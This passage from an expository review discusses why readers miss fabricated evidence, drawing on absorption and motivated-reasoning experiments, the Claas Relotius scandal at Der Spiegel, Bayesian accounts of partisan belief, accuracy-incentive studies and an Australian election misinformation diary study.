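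Looking for difficult words may also have distracted students from the plot, since those who did it made slightly more mistakes about what had happened. When Green and Brock adjusted for these mistakes, the difference in beliefs was no longer significant (p = 0.10), although it remained significant when they adjusted for how many story elements the students mentioned in their written thoughts (p = 0.04). The experiment also measured whether students agreed with ideas such as that loyalty matters, not whether they missed false details. The other experiment came closer to measuring error detection, but its attempt to manipulate absorption did not succeed.

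Telling readers that a story was fact or fiction made little difference in any of the four experiments. Some participants read the murder story as a newspaper report and others as a fiction magazine piece, but both groups were equally absorbed and, on most measures, held similar beliefs afterwards. The label also had no reliable effect on how many false notes they circled. About a third of participants in the first three experiments could not correctly say which version they had read, so they may not have noticed the label. But in the fourth experiment participants had to confirm the label before reading, and it still made no difference, even though 154 of 165 remembered it correctly. Apparently, an absorbing story can influence people even when they know it is fiction.

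But stories do not always have this influence. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports that exposure to conspiracy fiction did not persuade people.

### False facts in fiction

Other researchers have put checkable errors into stories and then tested people's general knowledge. In Braasch, Blair and Kreuz's *Oswald Assassinates Lincoln*, 101 people read six stories in which certain facts were correct, missing or wrong. One character, for example, mentions coming from the capital of Illinois and calls it either Springfield (correct) or Chicago (wrong). After reading the misleading versions, participants gave more of the wrong answers planted in them.

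The more absorbed participants were more likely to repeat the errors, but absorption accounted for only about 3% of the variation in these answers. As in the circling experiment, the researchers measured absorption but did not manipulate it. Absorbed readers may also have remembered more of the story, including its errors. Someone can answer "Chicago" because it comes to mind first, without having judged whether it was true.

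Fazio, Dolan and Marsh (2015), in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, found that people picked up more false facts from lists of sentences than from stories, even though the stories engaged them more. This suggests that absorption is not the main reason people pick up false facts. Readers also later repeated more errors when they had to fill in missing letters as they read the story, a task that drew their attention to individual words.

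This is good evidence that absorption is not necessary for learning false facts, and that it may matter less than how closely people read each sentence. It is weaker evidence about whether absorption affects noticing errors. Fazio and colleagues point out that a story might make readers less likely to notice an error but also less likely to remember it, because they focus on how events fit together rather than on incidental facts. A test given afterwards measures both effects together, so poorer memory could hide poorer detection.

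Readers can often do better when they are asked to find errors. *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2014) reports that participants who were asked to correct inaccuracies as they read made substantially fewer mistakes later. Many of them must have known the right answers already. For errors of this kind, people reading for the story seem to be able to recall what they know but not to use it.

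### Claas Relotius at Der Spiegel

In December 2018 the German news magazine Der Spiegel revealed that Claas Relotius, one of its most admired reporters, had invented people's words, histories and experiences. He wrote or contributed to about 60 pieces for the magazine and its website, and won around 40 awards. The fullest account is Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the final report of a three-person commission that included two people who worked for the magazine. Relotius declined to speak to the commission.

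The magazine had about 50 fact-checkers, but their rules were less strict for reportage, the scene-by-scene storytelling that Relotius specialised in, than for ordinary news. For instance, they had to do only limited checks on descriptions of places and social settings. A checker in Hamburg also could not easily verify what a reporter claimed to have seen alone on another continent.

Relotius took advantage of this. When a detail was contradictory or impossible to verify, he often said he had observed it himself or had seen the files on site. He asked checkers to look into trivial points and told them not to bother with others, saying he had the information from the local police. Juan Moreno, the reporter who eventually exposed him, warned the responsible checker about a story they had written together on a militia at the US–Mexico border. The checker replied that he was responsible only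 for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author.

Yet many of the false details could be checked. In 2015 a reader used a simple Google search to find mistakes in a Relotius story about a First World War shell that a woman had kept as a vase. He emailed the editors, but nobody seems to have followed up. Moreno found that the militiaman whom Relotius called "Jaeger" had appeared in *The New York Times* under another name. When Moreno visited him, the man said he had never met Relotius, and his hands did not have the tattoos Relotius had described.

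The commission blames weak procedures for many of these failures. The department that published most of the stories had its own checker, who covered every subject and part of the world and rarely consulted specialist colleagues. Other checkers who went back over Relotius's work found glaring errors that this checker had missed. The managers of the fact-checking department concluded that very careful work could have exposed the fabrications, but only if the checkers had been sceptical of Relotius to begin with.

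The stories' appeal helps explain why they were not. One of the department's editors told Relotius that he couldn't remember when a text had last affected him so much. He wrote that he had pictured another story as a film the whole time he was reading it, which is close to the vivid imagery that Green and Brock's questionnaire measures. Ullrich Fichtner, a senior editor, admitted that an editor who receives such a text enjoys its quality before looking for reasons to doubt it, and judges its drama and language rather than its truth. The commission concludes that reportage tempts writers to falsify and makes falsification hard to detect. Brigitte Fehrle, its outside member, later wrote in an article published by the Organization of News Ombudsmen that reportage depends more than any other genre on observations that often can't be verified.

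Some people did become suspicious. Klaus Brinkbäumer, then editor-in-chief, remembered thinking that the opening of Relotius's story about two boys whom Islamic State had used as suicide bombers was too perfect, but the same doubts appeared in the text, which seems to have reassured him. A team from the company's television arm met one of the boys and found that his name, his prison and his hopes for the future differed from those in the story. They accepted Relotius's explanations and took no further action, partly because they assumed that the fact-checkers had verified everything.

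Besides the appeal of the stories, the commission blames pressure to win prizes, the department's isolation from the rest of the magazine, poor fact-checking and a reluctance to deal with mistakes. Colleagues liked and trusted Relotius, and his stories suited the editors' view of the world, which is a different influence from absorption. An editor had described in advance the sort of characters he wanted for the border story. The commission had no comparable set of dull fabrications, so it could not tell how much longer the gripping ones went undetected because they were gripping.

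One of its proposals is that the magazine choose one article at random each week, so that checking would not depend on anyone having doubts. The checkers would ask the author for notes, photographs, recordings and contact details for the people in the article.

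## How people examine evidence they want to be true

Claas Relotius's stories gripped his editors, but they also fit the editors' view of the world, and people tend to look less closely at evidence for something they want to believe. Psychologists have studied this by recording how long people examine evidence and which tests they apply to it. A reader who stops early may still reach the right conclusion, but has fewer chances to discover that a quotation or figure is invented.

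### Different standards for welcome and unwelcome claims

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which most later work builds on, distinguishes between accuracy goals and directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer and use the methods they think most suitable, while those with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods that seem most likely to produce it. For example, someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may recall more of their past successes than failures.

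Kunda thinks that people who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they often give up the conclusion if they can't. But they don't notice that their wishes have guided the search for supporting facts, or that they might have built the opposite case from other things they know. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from other psychologists.

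If she is right, fabricated evidence should be especially effective with people who already favour the conclusion, because they need a respectable reason to accept it and an invented trial provides one.

Kunda also reviews experiments on people who expected to justify their judgments to others. They thought more carefully and showed less of several common biases, but only if they were told before they saw the information. Telling them afterwards, but before they gave their judgment, made no difference. Much of the useful effort therefore seems to happen during reading, and a person who skims a document whose conclusion they like may not make up for it by thinking harder later.

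It is less clear which wishes affect how people examine evidence. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, suggest that the best predictor is how central a belief is to a person's identity. A coffee drinker may resist a study about the harms of coffee because it threatens a daily pleasure, or because being a coffee drinker is part of who they are. Researchers have not settled whether the pleasure alone would be enough to cause this resistance.

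According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people who like a claim ask "Can I believe this?", while people who dislike it ask "Must I believe this?" *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) explains that someone asking the first question can soon stop looking, because all but the most outlandish claims have some supporting evidence. Someone asking the second has a reason to continue until they find a weakness, which almost any evidence has. The paper also reports that when people had to say which standard was appropriate for a claim, those who wanted to accept it chose a paraphrase of the first question and those who wanted to reject it chose a paraphrase of the second.

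When an experiment gives everyone the same evidence, it is easy to overlook that people normally choose when to stop looking for more. An essay on the website Read the Sequences compares ordinary inquiry to buying a house. Each visit takes time, and buyers have to decide when they have seen enough houses. A person can examine every piece of evidence fairly and still reach a biased conclusion by stopping the search when the evidence so far supports what they want to believe.

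### The saliva test

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people stop examining evidence sooner when they like the answer. In the first of three experiments, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, believing that they would have to work closely with the one they chose. They needed less information to decide that a dislikable student was the less intelligent one than to decide that he was the more intelligent one. In an account posted on the blog Decision Science News, the psychologist Dan Gilbert writes that people who liked a student kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something nice to say about him, while people who disliked him stopped after a few.

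In the next experiment, Ditto and Lopez told participants about an enzyme deficiency that could lead to disease of the pancreas, and gave them a paper strip to test their saliva. They told some participants that the strip would change colour if they had the enzyme, so an unchanged strip meant bad news. They told the others that it would change colour if they lacked the enzyme, so an unchanged strip meant good news. Participants decided for themselves when the result was complete.

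The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result and only its meaning differed. People for whom it was bad news took longer to decide that the result was final and were more likely to test it again. Across this experiment and the third, people with an unfavourable result also rated the test as less accurate and listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the test.

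Ditto and Lopez's experiment is probably the closest laboratory analogue to checking a document less because its contents are welcome. They recorded what people did, whereas most experimenters record only how convinced people say they are. The test was also fabricated, and people accepted it sooner when the result favoured them. But retesting could not have exposed the fabrication, because the same test paper would have given the same result again.

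People who accept good news quickly may also overlook how reliable it is. *Motivated Sensitivity to Preference-Inconsistent Information* (Ditto, Scepansky and colleagues, 1998) reports that people who received an unfavourable diagnosis considered how likely the test was to be wrong, while those who received a favourable one largely ignored it. If readers treat documents they want to believe in the same way, they would accept them on weaker evidence and also be worse at telling the good ones from the bad, because they would not have taken in the details that distinguish them.

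### Looking for evidence against a claim

The saliva test compared good news with bad news, so it can't show whether good news made people less careful than usual or bad news made them more careful. Two experiments by Dawson and colleagues help answer this. The experiments also measured whether people chose the right test, which matters more than how long people spent.

The experiments used a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In the original version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choices are E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Only about 20% of people usually get this right. Many turn over the 4, which can't disprove the rule, and leave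 out the 7.

In the first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University filled in a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in emotional lability, meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. They then used cards to test a claim that everyone of one type in a study of monks and rabbis had died early. Each card showed one man's emotional type on one side and whether he died early or late on the other. Of the students testing a claim about their own type, 46% chose the two cards that could disprove it, compared with 10% of those testing a claim about the other type.

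The second experiment used stereotypes that the 80 participants had suggested, such as "All women are bad drivers". When the stereotype was negative and about the participant's own group, 52% chose the right cards. Only 16% did so for negative stereotypes about other groups, 14% for positive stereotypes about their own group, and 20% for positive stereotypes about other groups.

Familiarity with a stereotype cannot explain the improvement, since people knew the flattering stereotypes about their own group just as well as the insulting ones. Dawson and colleagues also doubt that the successful participants were better reasoners in general. Those participants simply felt the claim could not be right, so they looked where a counterexample would be.

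These results suggest that the usual description of motivated reasoning is slightly misleading. People did no worse with flattering claims about themselves than with claims about others. They were bad at looking for disproof in general, and improved only when they disliked the claim. The comparison is weak, because only 14 people tested a flattering stereotype about their own group and the usual success rate was already too low to fall much. Still, readers may check neutral documents almost as little as ones they want to believe.

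### Arguing with uncongenial studies

The classic experiment on how people judge research that supports their views used studies that the experimenters had made up. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it.

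The researchers varied which method produced which result. Students on both sides found the study that supported their view more convincing and better conducted, so they judged the same method sound or flawed depending on whether they welcomed its result. Many of the faults they found were real. For example, neighbouring states do differ in more than their laws, but this is equally true when the comparison supports the reader's side.

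By the end, students on each side said that their views had become more extreme. These changes were self-reported, so they are weaker evidence than the students' ratings of the studies. Lord and colleagues suggested that people accept findings that suit their views at face value and scrutinise those that don't, but the ratings alone could not show that students had put more effort into examining one kind than the other.

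In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge gave participants arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action and asked them to be even-handed. Participants still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. When they wrote down their thoughts, they objected to the arguments they opposed and mostly accepted the ones they agreed with.

Taber and Lodge also let participants choose whose arguments to read, and people tended to choose sources on their own side. This could also undermine checking, because a reader who looks up an appealing statistic only on websites that share their politics may find it repeated several times and conclude that it is well supported. Both tendencies made participants' views more extreme, especially among those who knew most about politics.

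Ditto et al. (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, describe their meta-analysis of 51 experiments in which people judged nearly identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. Liberals and conservatives were about equally inclined to find the version that supported their politics more valid.

### Misreading a table of figures

A reader who puts effort into a statistic also needs the skill to interpret it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), argued that skill with numbers can make partisan bias worse. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of made-up results and asked what it showed. In one version, the results came from a trial of a skin cream for rashes:

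| Patients | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream. About 84% of those who did not use it improved (107 out of 128), compared with about 75% of those who did (223 out of 298). At first sight the cream seems to work because the 223 patients who used it and improved are by far the largest group.

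Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half the participants in each version, so the correct answer was sometimes that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban and sometimes that it was more likely to rise.

People with better number skills did better on the skin cream question. On the handgun question, their success depended heavily on whether the correct answer suited their politics. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that partisans with weaker number skills were about 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. For partisans with strong number skills, the gap was about 45 points.

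Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that even numerate people stop at the obvious reading when it is welcome. When it is unwelcome, they look again, work out the proportions and find the correct answer, which less numerate people can't do as easily. This explanation fits the saliva test well, but the researchers inferred the difference in effort from the answers rather than observing it.

Other experiments support the existence of the bias more consistently than the role of numeracy in it. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* found that both liberals and conservatives misread numerical results on several political issues when the results conflicted with their attitudes. Nurse and Grant, in *I'll See It When I Believe It* (2020), reported a pattern like Kahan and colleagues' with data about climate change. But Persson and colleagues, in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*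 (2021), did not confirm that the bias grows with numeracy.

In *Motivated Reasoning When Assessing the Effects of Refugee Intake*, Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues had 1,015 Swedish adults interpret a table about refugees and crime. People with a national outlook were 18 percentage points more likely than people with a global outlook to read the table correctly when it linked refugees to more crime, and 20 points less likely when it linked them to less crime. More numerate participants showed less of this bias.

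In a dissertation on confirmation bias, Bryant (2020) summarises earlier research as showing that high numeracy doesn't help people who are motivated to reach a particular answer. Replications have had mixed results, which don't support such a general conclusion. People do seem to misread figures in favour of what they want to believe, but whether numeracy reduces or worsens this probably depends on the topic and the task.

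Research on news headlines is more favourable to careful thinking. If people use reasoning mainly to defend their side, those who reason most should be especially likely to believe misleading headlines that favour it. *Beyond "fake news"* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) tested this on 1,973 Americans with headlines that were true, false or hyperpartisan, meaning misleading and one-sided accounts of real events. Participants also answered seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a common measure of how readily people think past their first intuition.

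People who did well on the puzzles were no more likely to accept false or hyperpartisan headlines that suited their politics. They were usually better, and never worse, at telling true headlines from the rest. But the puzzles measure a general habit, so the study can't show how much thought anyone gave to a particular headline.

### Stories that do not fit their outlet

Readers may also scrutinize a story less when it simply matches what they expected. *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments by Diane Jackson and Jennifer Hoewe, published in *Communication Research Reports*. Participants chose a news outlet from a list that labelled each one as liberal or conservative. The researchers then randomly gave them a liberal or conservative article about mask mandates or critical race theory in schools. Every article contained deliberate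 falsehoods. The first experiment compared students who identified with a party with students who did not, and the second compared adults with strong and weak party loyalties.

Partisans who read an article that matched the outlet's politics reported little mental effort, tended to rate the article as accurate and agreed with it. Those who read an article that clashed with the outlet's politics reported more effort, rated it less accurate and disagreed more. The pattern was strongest among people with strong party loyalties. Jackson and Hoewe interpret this as better detection of false claims.

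The evidence for that interpretation is weak. The researchers measured effort by asking readers whether the story was surprising for its source and whether it matched their expectations. A person can be surprised without thinking hard, so the answers mainly show that readers noticed the mismatch. Because every article contained falsehoods, the lower accuracy ratings may also reflect general distrust rather than better detection.

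Partisans also tend to choose outlets on their own side, so for many of them the unexpected article must have been the one they disagreed with, and they may have rated it lower for that reason. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not identify the article's political slant, which probably removed some of the least careful readers.

### When it makes sense to check some evidence less

The main objection to calling any of this a bias is that people don't have time to check everything, and surprising evidence is more likely to be wrong. A pharmacist who queries a prescription for ten times the usual dose but fills the ordinary ones without comment is using her time well.

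A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an item is fabricated, d the chance that a check would expose it, L the loss from relying on it and C the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × d × L > C

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and exposes 80% of fabrications, and relying on a fabrication leads to an hour of corrections. If 30% of surprising items are fabricated, checking one saves an average of 0.3 × 0.8 × 60, or 14.4 minutes of corrections. If only 5% of unsurprising items are fabricated, checking one saves an average of 2.4 minutes, which is less time than the check takes, so it makes sense to check only the surprising items.

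The conclusion changes with the stakes. If missing a fabrication would waste ten hours, checking an unsurprising item saves 24 minutes on average, so the reader should check both surprising and unsurprising items. For example, a lawyer about to file a brief can't justify leaving a citation unchecked just because it matches what she expected.

The objection also holds only if readers' doubts depend on how likely the evidence is to be wrong, rather than on what they hope is true. The saliva test makes it hard to separate the effects of hope and surprise, because most healthy people would find a sign of disease both unwelcome and surprising. Ditto et al. reply that Ditto and Lopez, among others, made prior beliefs equal across conditions and still found the difference. They add that in some experiments, people's feelings about unwelcome information explained why they rated it less valid. Surprise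 also seems unlikely to explain the results of the experiment with monks and rabbis, since few students would have had firm expectations about a link between emotional lability and early death.

Even people with an accurate sense of what is likely can be fooled by fabricated evidence. Someone who invents a quotation can choose words the audience expects to hear, which makes the quotation unsurprising but no more likely to be real. Relotius's border story, for instance, gave his editor the sort of characters the editor had asked for.

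A reader who checks only surprising items also never learns how many of the unsurprising ones are false. In the example, the true rate might be 15% rather than 5%, in which case checking an unsurprising item would save 7.2 minutes and be worthwhile. The reader would keep trusting the 5% figure, because the fabrications that show it is too low are among the items the reader doesn't check.

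## Whether people accept congenial falsehoods because of motive or prior knowledge

Psychologists largely agree that people accept congenial claims more readily than uncongenial ones, whether or not the claims are true, but they disagree about why. People who hope a story is true often also have reasons to expect it. A voter who distrusts a senator may want to hear that the senator took a bribe, and may also have read about her earlier scandals. If the voter accepts an invented report of a bribe, the cause could be the wish, the earlier reading or both.

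### Thresholds for congenial and uncongenial news

In the first of their four experiments, Gawronski and colleagues showed 60 political headlines to 189 Democrats and 184 Republicans. Half of the headlines favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans, and half of each set were false. Some participants said whether each headline was true, and the others said whether they would share it. The headlines appeared without a source, so nobody could rely on a newspaper's reputation.

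Participants who were asked to judge whether headlines were true could tell true ones from false ones about equally well whichever side the headlines favoured, but they had a much lower threshold for accepting congenial headlines. This difference in threshold had a partial eta squared of 0.59, and psychologists usually consider 0.14 large. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of variation that an effect explains once other effects are set aside.

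In the second experiment, reflecting more on the headlines improved people's discernment when they judged truth, but it did not change the difference between their two thresholds. None of the 15 traits examined in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reliably predicted that difference.

The pattern extends to politicians' statements. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, political agreement had an effect of about 0.66 on people's overall readiness to believe a statement but only about 0.08 on their ability to tell true statements from false ones.

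Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes research with made-up headlines such as "Trump Beats Grandmaster Chess Champion". Trump's supporters and opponents both believed made-up headlines that suited their views more than true headlines that did not. The strongest predictors of this bias included extreme views of Trump, which suggest a motive, and a one-sided media diet, which would also give people different background knowledge.

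### Believing falsehoods and doubting truths

When people accept congenial claims more readily than uncongenial ones, they may be too lenient with the first or too strict with the second. Gawronski and two co-authors argue in *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* (2025) that strictness is the larger problem, because people doubt uncongenial truths much more than they believe congenial falsehoods.

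Pfänder and Altay found the same asymmetry in 31 samples that included both congenial and uncongenial news. They scored how much more people doubted true news than believed false news. The score was 0.58 for uncongenial news and −0.20 for congenial news. The confidence interval for congenial news (−0.42 to 0.01) included zero, so they concluded there was no evidence of gullibility. Political agreement had no reliable effect on how well people told true news from false news (the estimated difference was 0.08).

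An interval that barely reaches zero is weak evidence that people are not gullible about congenial news. The asymmetry also depends on where zero falls, and answer scales and pictures affected how much doubt people expressed in these studies. If a different format made people 0.19 points less doubtful about everything, the two scores would be about equally far from zero. The difference of 0.78 between congenial and uncongenial news would stay the same, so it is the more dependable result.

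### Why the same results fit both explanations

One explanation for why people accept congenial falsehoods is that they protect beliefs central to a group they belong to, so they apply a lower standard to claims that help the group. The other is that they reason normally but start from different beliefs, which researchers often call "prior knowledge" even though some may be false.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how the second explanation works:

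odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose an unfamiliar website falsely reports that a senator took a bribe. Before seeing the report, one reader thinks there is an 80% chance she did, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. Both think the site is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable site would report the bribe if it happened and never otherwise, while an unreliable one would report it half the time whether or not it happened. The report therefore has a 75% chance of appearing if she took the bribe and a 25% chance if she didn't, so each reader should triple their odds that she took it.

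| | Reader who distrusts the senator | Reader who trusts the senator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bribe, before the report | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a bribe, after the report | 92% | 43% |
| Chance that the site is reliable, before | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the site is reliable, after | 62% | 29% |

If both readers call a claim true when they think it more likely than not, the distrustful reader accepts the fabrication and the trusting reader rejects it. Both use the same rule, and neither is influenced by what they wish were true. They also end up with different opinions of the website, because each has reason to think a source is accurate when its report matches what they already believe. The students who thought the death penalty study on their own side was better conducted might have reasoned this way.

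Signal detection can't separate the explanations either. Suppose a reader's prior beliefs make every congenial item, true or false, seem truer by k. Both z(H) and z(FA) then rise by k, so d′ stays the same and c falls by k. A reader who lowers their standard by k because they want to believe would produce the same figures.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that random assignment does not necessarily separate the effect of motive from that of prior beliefs. In one common type of experiment, researchers describe the same method as reaching either a congenial or an uncongenial result. In another, they attribute the same information to either the participant's own party or the opposing one. These changes affect both what participants would like to conclude and how plausible the information seems given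 what they already believe, so either could explain a difference between the groups.

*Bayesian or biased?* argues that several limitations weaken experiments that seem to show political bias growing with cognitive sophistication. Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* defends the idea of politically motivated reasoning, but it too treats truth-seeking Bayesian reasoning as a rival explanation, and it proposes an experimental design to tell the two apart.

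The two explanations can also overlap, because motive can shape what people know over time. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, lists selective news exposure as one source of partisan bias. Someone who spends years reading only outlets they agree with may later judge a fabricated story reasonably, given what they have read, but they may have chosen those outlets because agreement is comforting.

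Even when motive leads people to accept a falsehood, it may have little to do with party loyalty. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* notes that party and values are so closely linked in the United States that it is hard to tell whether people are protecting their group or defending values such as equality or authority.

### Changing the motive and keeping the knowledge the same

In their third experiment, Gawronski and colleagues boosted some participants' self-image and threatened that of other participants. If people accept congenial claims to protect their identity, a threat should widen the gap between their thresholds for accepting congenial and uncongenial claims. If the gap reflects confidence in what they know, a boost should widen it. Neither the threat nor the boost widened the gap, although the procedure changed how participants felt about themselves and how confident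 they were.

In an exploratory analysis, more confident people showed a larger gap when judging truth. The researchers treat this as preliminary support for the knowledge explanation. But the most committed partisans may also be confident, so the correlation doesn't rule out motive.

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, randomly assigned new identities to 1,411 American adults across two experiments, so the groups did not differ in what they already knew. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a phony personality test that placed them in Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece".

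People had a lower threshold for accepting statements that favoured their own team. Differences in knowledge cannot explain this, because people were assigned to teams at random. The study is therefore the clearest evidence that motive can produce the gap by itself.

The study of newly assigned teams doesn't show how much of the gap between Democrats and Republicans comes from motive. Partisans care far more about their side than people care about a team they joined minutes ago, but they also know far more about politics than most Americans know about Spanish and Greek Nobel laureates. Some participants may also have treated the task as a game and answered "true" without believing the statement.

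Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used the order of information to test for motivated reasoning. Under Bayes' rule, people should reach the same conclusion from the same facts in any order. But if learning which party supports a policy makes people want to like or dislike it, they should process later information differently, so a party's endorsement should have more influence when they see it first.

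The researchers chose real US ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties, and varied which party's endorsements each participant saw. An endorsement from the participant's own party affected how they planned to vote more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. This may not be blind loyalty, because the endorsement had no more influence when it came before the reasons than after, and people who sincerely think their party tends to support better policies would respond in the same way.

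A second study left out the parties and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing which side they would argue seems to have affected how they took in the information.

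These results need not contradict those from the Spanish and Greek teams. An order test detects a motive only if the motive changes how people process what comes next. It would miss a preference for one's own side that affects the final answer equally in both orders. The ballot propositions may also have mattered too little to participants' identities to provoke much bias, and the studies measured support for policies rather than belief in factual claims.

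### Paying people for correct answers

Researchers have also tried to motivate people to be accurate by paying them for correct answers. If partisans answer differently only because they know different things, a small payment should hardly affect the gap between their answers. Nieman Lab, a website about journalism, describes a 2015 study in which Democrats and Republicans answered questions about the economy under past presidents. A payment of about 17 cents per correct answer reduced the partisan gap by more than half.

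In four later experiments with 3,364 Americans, researchers offered some participants up to a dollar, depending on how many political headlines they judged correctly. The money reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly by making people more willing to believe true news that favoured the other side. In the first experiment, participants accepted 52% of those headlines when they could earn a bonus and 38% when they could not. Across the experiments, payment had no reliable effect on belief in false headlines, including congenial ones.

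People may have earned the money by guessing what fact-checkers would say. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because without payment, a message about the value of accuracy, together with a promise of feedback, also raised belief in uncongenial truths. However, the effect was smaller, and the message did not reliably reduce partisan bias overall.

Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, used material much closer to fabricated evidence. They summarised 20 little-known, politically charged findings from academic journals and altered half of the summaries to contradict the research. In the first of three studies, 350 Americans judged the summaries for either a flat fee or a fee that rose by 10 cents for each correct answer and fell by 10 cents for each mistake. The values of d′ and c below are approximate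 because they come from applying the signal detection formulas to the overall percentages rather than to each person's answers.

| Payment and claims | True accepted | Altered accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, congenial | 68.1% | 52.1% | 0.42 | −0.26 |
| Flat fee, uncongenial | 40.0% | 26.2% | 0.38 | +0.45 |
| Bonus, congenial | 65.8% | 41.8% | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Bonus, uncongenial | 46.5% | 25.2% | 0.58 | +0.38 |

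Without a bonus, people accepted twice as many altered findings that suited their politics as ones that didn't, although their discernment was almost the same for both kinds. The bonus improved discernment a little and narrowed the gap between the thresholds for the two kinds by about a third, from 0.71 to 0.48. It also reduced belief in congenial fabrications by about 10 percentage points, whereas payment had not reduced belief in false headlines. This may be because a false headline often looks suspicious in itself, but readers have little besides their existing beliefs to help them judge an altered research finding.

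Larger stakes did not reduce the bias more than smaller ones. When Stein and colleagues raised the bonus and the penalty to $1.50 per claim in a second study of 402 participants, the bias fell by only 21.6%. The remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 in lost bonuses. In a third study, people could call any claim false at no risk. Even when the penalty for accepting a false claim was three times the bonus for accepting a true one, most of the partisan difference remained. Participants seem to have believed many of their wrong answers.

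These experiments separate sincere from insincere answers better than they separate motive from knowledge. A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to stop saying things they don't believe, but it gives no such reason to people whose wishes have already shaped their beliefs, because they expect their answers to earn the bonus. Kunda's account predicts this, since people who build a case for what they want to believe don't notice that they are doing so. The bias that remains when people are paid could therefore come from different knowledge, sincere motivated reasoning, or both.

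### What a stated belief shows

When a survey respondent calls a false claim true, they may believe it, be guessing, or be showing support for their side, which political scientists call cheerleading. In a series of experiments, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) took features that encourage guessing out of questions about political facts, and the gap between the parties shrank by roughly 40%. They attribute much of the usual gap to guesses that follow people's politics, rather than to people knowingly giving wrong answers.

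A guess can still matter, since someone with no firm view of an invented statistic may repeat it because it fits what they expect of their opponents. But a survey answer doesn't show how firmly someone holds a belief. If paying respondents a few cents removes a third of the partisan difference, researchers should not treat the whole difference as conviction.

People have a stronger reason to be right when they own shares in a company, vote or decide on medical treatment than when they answer most surveys. They often have less reason to be right in their everyday political reading, and may then judge claims much as unpaid participants do.

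### Suspicions during an Australian election

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *People rely on their existing political beliefs to identify election misinformation*, studied people's suspicions outside an experiment. In the week before Australia's 2025 federal election, they asked people in four closely contested districts to send in the political misinformation they came across each day and explain why they thought it was wrong. Thirty-eight people submitted 254 examples.

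A professional fact-checker then assessed the material. Of the 156 items in the published breakdown, the fact-checker rated 37% true, 10% false, 24% misleading, 14% lacking evidence, 12% lacking context and 4% satire. If misinformation includes misleading and unsupported claims, participants were right to object to about 60% of the items, but they also rejected many accurate ones.

The most common reason participants gave, for 28% of items, was that the content contradicted their existing knowledge or experience. They cited perceived bias for 22% and emotional content such as fearmongering for 13%. They relied on an outside source or a trusted person for only 4% of judgments. On average, participants were slightly more certain when they relied on what they already knew than when they had checked elsewhere (3.89 versus 3.75 on a five-point scale), but only eight ratings came from participants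 who had checked.

One participant rejected a television advertisement that cited OECD figures showing a larger fall in disposable income in Australia than in other member countries. They called it "false and wrong" because they believed that the Labor government had managed the economy well, but the fact-checker confirmed the figures. The participant's explanation doesn't show whether they doubted the advertisement because it conflicted with their prior belief, as a Bayesian would, or because they were loyal to Labor and disliked the message.

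The diaries can't show how many fabrications people missed, because participants sent in only what they suspected. The daily request may also have led them to submit doubtful examples to complete the task. Park and colleagues used one fact-checker and a small group of participants, so the percentages may not hold for Australians in general.

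## How easy reading and repetition make claims seem true

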